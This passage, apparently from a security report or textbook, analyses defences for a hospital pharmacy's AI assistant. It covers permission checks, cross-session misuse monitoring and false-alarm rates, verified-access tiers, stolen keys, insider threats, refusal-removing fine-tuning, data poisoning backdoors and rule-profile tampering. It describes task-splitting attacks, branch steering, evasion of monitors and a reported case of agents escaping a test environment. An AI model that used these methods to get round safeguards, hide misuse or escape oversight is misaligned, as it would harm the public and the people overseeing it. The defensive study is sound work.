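They also worked out how weaker arrangements would handle 1,732 test scenarios. A guard on the graphical interface alone gave the right result in 33.3% of them, and one policy shared by all interfaces did so in 83.1%. In 96 of the 292 scenarios where the shared policy failed, an agent obtained approval on one route and used it on another, where the default settings might differ. In another 96, the target or the permissions changed between approval and action. In the remaining 100, permitted steps combined into a forbidden one, such as reading a confidential document and then sending it outside.

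The full protocol handled every scenario correctly. It ties each approval to one route and one state of the records, and rechecks both at the moment of action. If the confirmation of an action gets lost, the protocol reports the outcome as uncertain and prevents the same request from running twice. For a pharmacy, that would avoid a duplicate order. Zhu and Wang wrote the scenarios to exercise these particular protections, which makes the perfect score less impressive. They also keep the code and test data private, so outsiders can't rerun the tests.

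The protocol refuses any request from an unregistered interface, even if the request resembles a permitted action. This default is safer because forgetting to register a route blocks legitimate work, which staff then report. If unknown routes were allowed, the mistake might go unnoticed until an attacker found it. However, the protocol can refuse only requests that reach the check. Zhu and Wang's proof assumes that the inventory matches the real system, so the guarantee does not cover a route missing from both the inventory and the staff's review.

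### Can an expert prompt order morphine?

For the pharmacy's public assistant, the hospital can list the ways in which a conversation might lead to an order and close each one:

| Possible route to an order | What closes it |
|---|---|
| The ordering tool | It is not on the permitted list, and the ordering service rejects the assistant's account |
| The stock tool | Its database account can read but not write |
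| The supplier's website | The assistant has no browser |
| An email to the supplier | The assistant has no mail tool |
| A script | The assistant cannot run code |
| The staff assistant | It does not accept requests from the public one |
| Anything else | Refused by default |

The first row needs both measures. Zhu and Wang cite research showing that hiding a tool from the agent is not enough, because a scripted program can call a tool that isn't on the agent's list. The ordering service itself must therefore reject such calls.

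With these routes closed, even if the funded team takes complete control of the model, it can only propose actions, and the only one that will run is a stock lookup. Garby and colleagues prove a similar result for their own system. If a plan contains no advance approvals, even a fully compromised model has no authority beyond the guarded tools, provided the developer has labelled the data sources correctly and kept the checks in place.

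Repeated attempts don't help either, since repetition helps only when each attempt has some chance of success. Neither the scripter's weekend of automated prompts nor the team's months of work on new jailbreaks will get past the permission check.

The team would do better to attack the software around the model. It could look for a programming error in the check, a stock tool that accepts more than lookups, or a route the table leaves out. These are ordinary security problems, and the hospital can reduce them by keeping the check short and giving the assistant few tools.

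### Where the guarantee stops

A permission check enforces only what the rules say, so an action the rules permit can still cause harm. A thief could ask the public assistant how much morphine the pharmacy has in stock. The hospital can forbid lookups of controlled drugs, but only if somebody thinks of it beforehand.

In both successful attacks on the agent built by Garby and colleagues, the user had told it to make a payment by following instructions in a file, and the attacker had changed the file. The payment was therefore an action the user had requested. Debenedetti and colleagues recorded the same kind of failure and excluded it from CaMeL's threat model. A spending limit or human approval would reduce the damage, but neither would show whether the file is genuine.

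An attacker can also influence which permitted path an agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In their tests, misleading content on a web page could direct the agent down a branch that the planner had written for an innocent purpose. Policies are of little help here because the same click might close a notice or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen.

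The check cannot stop harmful text, because the model calls no tool when it explains how to make a controlled drug. The pharmacy still needs classifiers for such answers.

The guarantee also fails if someone compromises the check, its signing key or its rules. Zhu and Wang assume that the attacker cannot alter the checking software or forge the records that authenticate approvals. Anyone who stole a key used to sign those records could forge an approval. In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly assume that the core of OpenClaw, a popular agent program, is intact. But they note that users can change its settings to turn off both plug-in signature checks and the sandbox that confines what the agent runs.

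If nothing stops the pharmacy's administrator from editing the permitted list, he can add the ordering tool and give the assistant's account permission to order, without any such technical attack.

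## Accounts, verified access and monitoring across requests

Trained refusals, classifiers and permission checks each apply to one request or action, or at most one conversation. They can therefore miss the attack Glukhov and colleagues described, in which a user combines permissible answers into something forbidden. They are more likely to miss it if the user asks each question in a separate conversation.

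Criminals already split their work across sessions and files, according to the Talos prompt logs described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who targeted about fifty organisations. One AI agent divided the work among many others, and the group saved stolen passwords and lists of targets so that each session could continue from the last.

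The requests can be ordinary. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites the person who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, whose questions to ChatGPT included whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A service that refused such questions would mostly turn away people with harmless reasons for asking.

### How much dividing a task helps

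To measure how much an attacker benefits, Brown and colleagues needed questions that a capable model could answer but would refuse, and that a weak, freely available model would get wrong. They generated 4,800 candidates and kept fifty in biology. In their simulated attack, the weak model split each question into harmless-looking parts, sent these to a stronger model and assembled the replies. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly.

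| Stronger model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak without dividing | Question divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

Dividing the questions helped most against the models that refused most often. It helped little against o3-mini, which answered most of the questions when asked directly. The questions were multiple-choice, so guessing accounts for some of the correct answers, and answering correctly is far from having a working weapon. Newer models have also replaced all four models.

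In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models the same tasks and changed only how they delivered them. Each task was to work towards either a phishing kit (a fake login page and an email that leads to it) or an incendiary device, and a run counted as successful if it met at least half of the criteria on a checklist. The success rate was 18.7% when all the parts arrived in one message, 26% when they arrived one by one in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each part had its own session. The models refused less often in separate sessions. This weakness is common, but dividing the work made no meaningful difference with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4.

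### From a request to a ban

To notice a project divided in this way, a service has to link the requests, score them together and act on the score.

Linking requests usually relies on an account or an API key, a secret string that identifies a customer's software to the service. The pharmacy's provider sees one key for the whole website, so the funded team's questions arrive mixed with every other visitor's. The hospital could separate them by making visitors sign in, but this would put off some of the people it wants to help.

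Some warning signs are easy to compute. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests looking for repeated variants of a refused request and for sudden changes in what a user seems to want. These signs would reveal the pharmacy's scripter, but the funded team may never receive a refusal, so a monitor has to assess what the team's requests could accomplish together.

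Monitoring a user's history is hard because it soon becomes too long for a model to read in full, and most of it is harmless. Brown and colleagues took up to 400 requests from each simulated user, kept the thirty most suspicious and gave those to a model to judge. They report the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For the larger of their two models, the AUC rose from 0.71 on single requests to 0.86 on histories. False alarms still became much more common when harmful requests made up only a small part of an attacker's history. Azarafrooz's *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar limited-size memory that keeps the most informative fragments.

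Isak and Dressman object that a limited memory may discard a fragment before anyone can tell that it matters. Their detector, Magnet, uses a checklist instead. Experts list the components that each kind of attack requires, and a model marks those that appear in the answers from each session. Marks are permanent, and Magnet flags the user once they cover a chosen fraction of the components of any one attack. In 336 test cases, a detector that read each session separately caught 44.6% of attacks, one with a limited memory caught 72%, and Magnet caught 75%. Most of the gain therefore came from keeping any history. Magnet can't recognise an attack that no expert has listed.

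A monitor can detect misuse accurately but flag it too late to prevent harm. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. Their best approach reached an AUC of 0.95 on divided tasks. But every monitor did poorly on these tasks when it got credit only if its first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal. After a late flag, a provider can still ban the account but can't recover stolen data.

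When a score is high enough, the provider can have someone read the conversations, refuse more of the account's requests, limit how fast it can send them, or ban it. Anthropic banned the accounts of the group that targeted fifty organisations. A ban does little to stop an attacker who can easily get new accounts, but it can seriously harm an honest customer.

### Why most alarms are false

In a hypothetical example, a service has 10 million accounts, of which 100 are abusive. Its detector catches 99% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It therefore flags 99 abusive accounts and about 10,000 honest ones, so only about 1% of its flags are correct.

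In general, suppose a fraction π of accounts is abusive, and the detector flags a fraction *r* of these and a fraction *f* of the others. The share of flags that are correct is then π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*). When π is this small, improving *r* hardly raises that share, which depends almost entirely on *f*, as the other invented detectors in the table show.

| Detector | Abusive accounts flagged (of 100) | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
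|---|---|---|---|
| The one above | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Catches every abusive account | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Wrongly flags only 0.001% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| The first one, then a second check that keeps 90% of the abusive accounts and 1% of the honest ones | 89 | 100 | 47% |

The last row assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If both flag chemistry teachers as poisoners, the second check removes far fewer false alarms.

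An automatic ban at the first flag would remove about a hundred honest customers for each abuser. Human review avoids that, but at ten minutes per account, reviewing the first detector's flags would take nearly 1,700 hours. A provider can reserve bans for confirmed cases and use a milder response to unconfirmed flags, such as the stricter refusals that OpenAI applies to flagged users of GPT-6 Astra.

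Published detectors raise far more false alarms than the invented one. Magnet's scores imply that about 95% of its flags were correct, but that was on a balanced set of cases. If half of those cases were attacks, Magnet wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 360,000 honest accounts in the example. The real number would probably be lower, because some of the harmless test cases were failed attacks, which look more suspicious than ordinary traffic. Pramod and colleagues avoid the problem of balanced sets by reporting how much misuse a monitor catches at a fixed rate of false alarms. Their limit is 10%, which would allow up to a million honest accounts to be flagged in the example.

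### When the service cannot link requests

These detectors all assume that the service knows which requests come from the same person. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, study what happens if it doesn't. If three accounts that the service can't link each ask for one part of a program, one attacker may control all three, or three strangers may happen to be asking. The service receives the same requests in both cases, so no analysis of the requests can tell the two cases apart.

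Sun and colleagues also calculate how many honest requests a service would block if it blocked such requests anyway. An attack fails if the service blocks any one of its parts, so the service loses the fewest honest requests by blocking the part of each attack that honest users request least. Let *D* be the sum, across attacks, of the number of honest requests for that part, and let *B* be the number of honest requests the service is willing to block. The lowest attack success rate the service can achieve is then 1 − *B*/*D*, or zero once *B* reaches *D*.

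For example, Sun and colleagues considered 91 tasks with a total of 365 parts, and one honest request for each part. *D* is 91, so stopping every attack means refusing 91 of the 365 honest requests, or 25%. Even this assumes the attacker can't retry. With enough retries, the attacker becomes almost certain to succeed at any low rate of false refusals.

The formula applies when honest requests also come from unfamiliar accounts. If honest users keep returning through accounts that the service recognises, the service can treat newcomers with more suspicion, which makes a useful defence possible against an attacker who doesn't retry. In experiments with synthetic programming tasks, none of ten policies stopped the attacks while keeping false refusals within 1% for honest requests that matched part of an attack and 0.5% for unrelated requests. Sun and colleagues conclude that a defence needs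 something beyond the requests, such as reliable identity or a cost for each new account.

### Looser rules for verified users

Under verified access, a provider checks who a customer is and what the work is for, then relaxes some safeguards for that customer. This gives the provider more reliable identities. Anthropic, for example, offers the same underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos. According to an Anthropic help page, Fable 5 and 5.1 have additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology, that Mythos 5 and 5.1 lack. These safeguards let Anthropic offer Fable more widely.

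OpenAI divided access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. The public version, released in September 2026, refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that month that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI plans to give more organisations access under less restrictive safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

Access tiers like these are meant to address the complaint that safeguards obstruct people who defend computer systems. The false refusals in Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 5 partly support that complaint. Relaxing the rules for anyone who claims to be a defender would not help, because Talos found attackers making the same claim.

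Vetting also makes each flag more likely to be correct. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a programme admits 10,000 customers and one is abusive. The detector from the earlier example would probably flag that customer and about ten honest ones, so roughly 9% of its flags would be correct instead of 1%. Reviewers would also know who the flagged customers were.

A large bank can easily prove what it does during vetting, but an independent researcher may have little evidence to offer and remain subject to the rules for public users. Verified accounts are also more attractive to thieves because they give access to a less guarded model. Anthropic reports that criminal groups have tried to reach restricted models through vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. It tried more than a dozen routes to an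 unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

Anthropic's report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and only one case involved a Fable or Mythos model. This is weak evidence that the tiers work, because the report presents selected cases, Fable 5 had been available only since June, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it found.

### Stolen keys and resold access

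Criminals can avoid vetting by impersonating a customer who has already passed it. The group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 used customers' login details found in public sources, according to Security Affairs. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says the group altered the services it accessed and resold access to them, along with instructions for making prohibited content. Buyers made sexual images of celebrities without their consent, among other content. CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme* (2025) reports thousands of prohibited images.

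Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in December 2024 and later named four developers, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft divides the network into creators who made the tools, providers who distributed them, and users. Only the creators needed much skill, and a user with no more ability than the pharmacy's curious visitor could buy the tools.

A stolen key undermines account monitoring because the service adds the thief's requests to the owner's history, and any ban applies to the owner. In more recent cases, Anthropic found that extortionists had used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and that a hacktivist had run a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The thieves took these keys from Anthropic's customers, not from Anthropic.

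Stricter identity checks at sign-up would not have prevented these thefts. Such checks do make false accounts harder to open, but the Russian-speaking group also had bots that got through them at exchanges and marketplaces. The provider may still notice a theft, because a thief seldom uses an account as its owner does. If the pharmacy's key were suddenly used to ask many questions about breaking into routers, the change would be obvious to anyone who could compare this week's requests with last month's. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that each request might look ordinary on its own.

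### Monitoring data that the provider does not keep

That comparison requires stored data, but many companies have bought AI services on the condition of zero data retention, which means the provider discards prompts and answers after analysing them. Anthropic's older safeguards for these customers examined only individual requests, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

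In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all customers' Fable and Mythos data for 30 days. It expected the policy to be unpopular, as Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, and customers objected. Some must follow rules about who may see legal files or drug-safety reports. Others would have had to notify their clients and rewrite contracts before another company could hold the data, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

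That September announcement promised a system that would store the data with the customer. Until that system was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable. For nearly three months, it apparently accepted weaker monitoring of those customers to keep their business.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards opened as a public beta on 23 November 2026. It works in four steps:

- The customer stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account for 30 days, encrypted with its own keys.
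- Automated software scans the stored data for patterns across requests, such as signs of an attack or a stolen key. Metz reports occasional scans of 15 minutes.
- If the software finds a pattern, it creates a "Safety Case". Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, lists its contents as the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or answers.
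- The customer's security team investigates and reports back. Anthropic also receives an alert but can't read the conversations.

In the base-rate example, finding 99 abusers requires investigating about 10,000 honest accounts. If the provider's employees do this, they may read patients' questions or a law firm's drafts. Under the new system, only the customer's own staff investigate, and they already have clearance for such material. A thief could still steal data that strict zero retention would have deleted, though encryption reduces this risk. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that even the customer's staff can't read the stored safety records directly.

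Detection gets worse in some respects. The customer must now provide staff to review alerts, and a small hospital may have nobody available. On Anthropic's own platform, the system covers ordinary requests sent through the main programming interface but doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, batch jobs or managed agents. Thirty days of data would cover the three-week theft, but a patient attacker could spread a project over several months. If the scans treat each customer separately, an attacker with keys from five companies would leave only a fifth of the pattern in each company's storage.

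Neither Anthropic nor anyone else has published how many attacks the system catches or how many false alarms it raises. Diario TI's *Anthropic lanza EFS* notes that the system's effectiveness can be judged only once it is used more widely.

Metz describes an early OpenAI trial of "private inference", which would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its model processes them. A provider could then monitor across requests only if the scanning software ran inside the same protected environment as the model.

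How much detection a provider should give up for privacy depends on how well it knows the customer. A bank has a strong reason to investigate an alert about its own stolen key, so Anthropic loses little by leaving the investigation to the bank. But if the customer is the abuser, the same arrangement leaves the abuser to review the evidence of its own abuse.

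## Insiders with access to weights, training data or credentials

The hospital can choose its own administrator, but it has no say over most of the insiders its assistant depends on. Engineers at the model's developer can copy or change the weights. Data teams and annotators supply the examples the model learns from, and technicians at the cloud company maintain the servers. Any of these people might weaken the assistant without changing any setting in the hospital's rule profile.

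### Different people with the same access

A careless insider might post a password in public code, or turn off a filter for a test and forget to turn it back on. Training and better software help prevent such mistakes but do little to stop a malicious employee, who knows which logs colleagues read and can wait for a holiday, when fewer of them are watching. A coerced employee acts for someone else, perhaps a government that threatens their family, and may have far more skill and money behind them than their job suggests. A background check at hiring can't detect coercion that begins later.

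Contractors often have narrower access than employees, but another company usually hires and vets them. An outsider with a stolen staff account has passed no vetting, but their behaviour may look odd because they don't know how the account's owner normally works.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed two failures involving contractors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and logging of flagged traffic. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors could not have screened out even the less expert of the would-be weapon-makers Anthropic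 plans for.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 others and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring, but Sonnet 5 may have missed dangerous conversations among the 133 million exchanges. Anthropic wrote that finding this fault made it more likely that there are similar faults it doesn't know about.

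In the other case, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no classifiers blocking biological content. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it from an outside tip. The route had already been open for several weeks, so the 90 minutes show how fast Anthropic responded but not how well it can detect an insider.

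### From a public forum to a private repository

In July 2026 rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron, showed how quickly an outsider can acquire an employee's access. In *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), they describe starting on 23 July with the software behind OpenAI's public help forum. By 25 July they had used a flaw in it and another in OpenAI's login system to take over several employees' ChatGPT accounts. Rai, in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that mentions only one employee's account.

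An employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's private code repository. The researchers used it to open a harmless pull request (a proposed code change), then stopped testing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in its own systems about 14 hours after they first reported the problem, and later paid them $6,500. It said the payment was only for that flaw, because its bounty programme excluded tests against the forum.

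In under 72 hours, the researchers' access grew from a public website to private code, and potentially to any email or chat service that employees had connected to their accounts. Their skill hardly changed in that time, although Claude Opus 4.8 helped them find one of the flaws. Background checks on OpenAI's staff would not have helped, since logging in to the company's forum was enough to expose an employee.

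rootxharsh and colleagues did not try to reach model weights or get their change accepted, so the case doesn't show that they could have altered a model. A pull request normally needs a reviewer's approval before it takes effect. It does show that an employee who connects an agent to several services makes the password to that one account much more valuable to a thief.

### What each kind of access defeats

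An insider's access determines which protections he can ignore.

| Access | Protections that stop mattering | Protections that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and copying the weights | Classifiers, permission checks and account monitoring, because the copy runs elsewhere; trained refusals, once the thief retrains the copy | Gaps in the model's knowledge that the developer created on purpose |
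| Changing the weights in place | Trained refusals and the ranking of instructions; possibly probes | Separate classifiers, permission checks, account monitoring |
| Adding training data | Refusals and pre-release tests, for behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears | Separate classifiers, permission checks |
| Using the model without safeguards | Classifiers, and monitoring too if the same switch turns off the logs | Trained refusals, and permission checks that run elsewhere |

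A stolen account can give any of these kinds of access, depending on whose it is. An annotator's account might let a thief add training data but do nothing else.

### Why control of the weights removes refusals

Refusal training leaves the underlying ability in place, so further training can undo it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) broke the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for under $0.20. They did this through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, without access to the weights. A provider can screen the examples that customers send to such a service, but not the examples a thief uses to train a stolen copy of the model.

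They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals, though less. A careless engineer could therefore do some of the same damage while teaching a model the hospital's stock codes. A later paper by Qi and colleagues, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), offers one likely explanation. It found that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, so a small adjustment to those tokens can undo much of the training.

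*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) trained models against simulated fine-tuning attacks to make refusals harder to remove, and reported that the protection lasted through hundreds of steps of further training. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) retested defences of this kind and found that small changes to the attack, in some cases just a different random starting point, could defeat them. The original tests had covered too few attacks, as had those of the classifiers that Nasr and colleagues broke.

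*Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed texts about biological dangers before training, so that the model had less dangerous knowledge to recover. The resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such texts. That is far more fine-tuning than ten examples, and the thief must also find the texts. But the models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. Developers also can't filter out knowledge that their customers need, such as what a pharmacy needs to know about controlled drugs.

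A separate classifier has its own weights, so it will keep scoring the assistant's answers after the main model is changed, as long as the traffic still passes through it. A probe is more vulnerable because its developers fitted it to the original model's activations, which retraining may shift. The permission check doesn't depend on the model behaving well. An engineer who secretly retrained the pharmacy's model could make it recommend dangerous doses, but the permission check would still stop it from ordering morphine.

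Classifiers, permission checks and account monitoring don't help once someone has copied the weights, because the thief can run the copy on their own computers without any of these defences. The only protections that remain are those in the weights, which the thief can change.

### How few documents can plant a behaviour

An insider who can't change the weights may still be able to poison the training data, adding examples that teach the model something its developer did not intend. This may create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

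*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every model tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models were trained on proportionately more data. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents did not work reliably. The result contradicts a common assumption that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison.

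For the largest model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion training tokens. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the data would have had to supply 260 million tokens. The number of documents required stayed about the same even though the largest model trained on more than twenty times as much data as the smallest, so adding clean data did not weaken the attack.

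The models tested were much smaller than those now on sale, and nobody knows whether the number of documents needed stays constant at that larger scale. Producing gibberish is also simple and does little harm. Teaching a model to drop its refusals or write insecure code after a trigger may take more documents, and later safety training may remove what the attacker planted.

An outsider also has to get the documents into the training data, which may be harder than writing them. An insider on the data team can skip that step, and spot checks are unlikely to catch him. If a dataset holds 100 million documents and 250 are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 10,000 at random has about a 2.5% chance of seeing even one. Recording who supplied each document is more practical. Natanzi and Tang recommend tracking where data came from, signing datasets so that later changes show, and keeping some evaluations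 private. Signing does not expose poison added before the dataset was signed.

### What the controls guarantee

Least privilege, which gives each person only the access their work requires, reduces the number of people who could do harm. Two-person approval then prevents any of them from acting alone. Suppose each employee with access to the weights has a 0.1% chance each year of becoming willing to steal them, independently of the others.

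| Arrangement | Chance per year that someone can steal the weights |
|---|---|
| 200 people, each able to act alone | 18% |
| 20 people, each able to act alone | 2% |
| 20 people, two of whom must agree | 0.02% |

The last figure is the most fragile because it holds only if people become dishonest independently of one another. A foreign intelligence service would recruit two people who approve each other's requests, and a manager might order both to comply. A busy colleague may also approve a request without reading it, so one dishonest person is enough. But requiring a second person's approval does stop a thief with a single stolen account, if the approver checks with the account's owner.

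A plan on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) combines the two controls. Staff would get temporary access to weights, with minimal permissions, after giving a reason, using a hardware key and obtaining approval. The plan dates from October 2024 and is not binding, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic does today.

Limits on outgoing data make theft slower. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and the only exit from the network carries 10 gigabytes a day, copying them takes 100 days, which gives monitors that long to notice. The limit has to apply to every exit, including disks that people carry out of the building. It can't protect a trade secret that fits in an email. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, Anthropic restricted outbound network traffic when it introduced its stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

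Logs may expose an insider who can't rewrite them. In a tamper-evident log, each entry carries a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint: *h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *entry*ᵢ). Changing an old entry changes every fingerprint after it, so someone outside the insider's control who holds a recent fingerprint can detect the alteration. An insider who controls every copy can recalculate the whole chain. The method also can't restore an event that the system never recorded, such as the flagged traffic from Anthropic's contractors.

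Somebody still has to notice the suspicious entries, and most alarms about employees will be false for the same reason as most alarms about customers. Decoys avoid much of this problem. Anthropic's plan includes fake model weights, which nobody has a legitimate reason to open, so an alarm from one is much more likely to be genuine. But an insider who knows where the real weights are can avoid the decoys.

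OpenAI now monitors all internal use of Codex, according to a company statement in RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ може зламати систему зсередини*. It tested the new monitors on a replay of the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. Similar monitoring might have detected the Hacktron researchers, who worked through an employee's Codex, but the replay tested misbehaving agents, not stolen accounts. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, tested OpenAI's security systems for three weeks and found several weaknesses.

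Hardware attestation lets a customer check which model is running. A security chip in the server calculates a fingerprint of the loaded software and weights, and signs it with a key that should never leave the chip. The customer can compare this fingerprint with that of the approved model. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so the pharmacy could discover that a technician at the cloud company had substituted another model.

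This property holds only if the chip's key is safe, the chip measures everything that matters, and the customer's request goes to the machine that signed. Someone with physical access to the server may be able to attack the chip. Attestation also can't show that the approved model is sound. If a member of the developer's data team had planted a backdoor before release, the chip would still correctly report that the approved model was running. Anthropic (2026) lists "provable inference" among the ambitious security projects in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals.

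RAND's 2024 report organises controls like these into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the attacker category with the same number. SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders. The report advises companies to keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, give fewer people access, set up insider-threat programmes, and use hardware that protects the weights while the model runs. For SL5, it also recommends physical limits on outgoing data and completely isolated networks for work on the weights. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that its early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, when powerful AI may already exist.

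### Which insiders developers and lawmakers plan for

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. It described the previous level as a defence against opportunistic theft of the weights, and ASL-3 as suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers. ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 treat insiders differently, despite their similar names.

An earlier version of ASL-3 excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That same month, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The policy defined sophisticated insiders by access rather than skill, as anyone who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. ASL-3 therefore covered an employee who would first have to break into those systems, but excluded insiders with access, who were best placed to steal the weights.

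According to the record of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), ASL-3 addresses the danger that large numbers of people will use an unguarded model to help them make weapons. Anthropic considered a universal jailbreak a likelier route to this than theft, and thought that the few employees capable of theft did not significantly affect the risk. This argument is reasonable if a thief keeps the model to himself, but much weaker if he publishes it, because one theft would then give everyone an unguarded copy that Anthropic could not withdraw.

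Anthropic's current policy separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company commits to keep at least its ASL-3 protections at its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. The recommendations go much further. Anthropic argues that once AI can automate the work of large research teams, even malicious insiders with the highest level of access should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. It also recommends that internal controls bind everyone "up to and including the company's CEO" and that security be roughly at RAND's SL4.

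Anthropic states that it cannot commit to these recommendations on its own. It promises to delay development in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained. Its plan for insiders relies mostly on detection. By January 2027, it aims to keep central records of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems.

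California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". Each company decides how strong that protection should be. The law also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, which matters because colleagues may be the first to notice a dishonest insider.

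The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is more specific. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and insiders must be among them. Its listed measures include background checks on employees and contractors who could reach unreleased weights, training staff to recognise and report insider threats, and checking training data for signs of tampering. It also treats the model as a possible insider, listing sandboxes that prevent a model from copying itself out. Companies may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. Background checks would have been relevant to Anthropic's contractors, but they would not have stopped the researchers who reached OpenAI's repository through its forum.

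## Compromise of the rule profiles

An insider who wants the pharmacy's assistant to order morphine can edit the hospital's rule profile and does not need the model's weights or training data. He may not need the settings console either, because other people and programs handle the profile before the safety layer enforces it.

### From a draft to a running rule

| Step | What happens in the pharmacy | Who could alter the profile |
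|---|---|---|
| Writing | The chief pharmacist drafts a rule, or a model turns her request into settings | The author, or anyone who can change the request |
| Review | The administrator reads the draft and approves it | The reviewer, or an author who can skip the review |
| Storage | The cloud company keeps the approved file | Cloud staff, or anyone with a stolen key that can write to the store |
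| Loading | The assistant's software reads the file and builds the system prompt | The software's programmers, or anyone whose files it also reads |
| Combination | The software merges the pharmacy's rules with the hospital's and the cloud company's | Whoever decides which profile takes precedence |
| Updating | An editor changes a rule that is already in force | The editors, and any program that can save changes for them |

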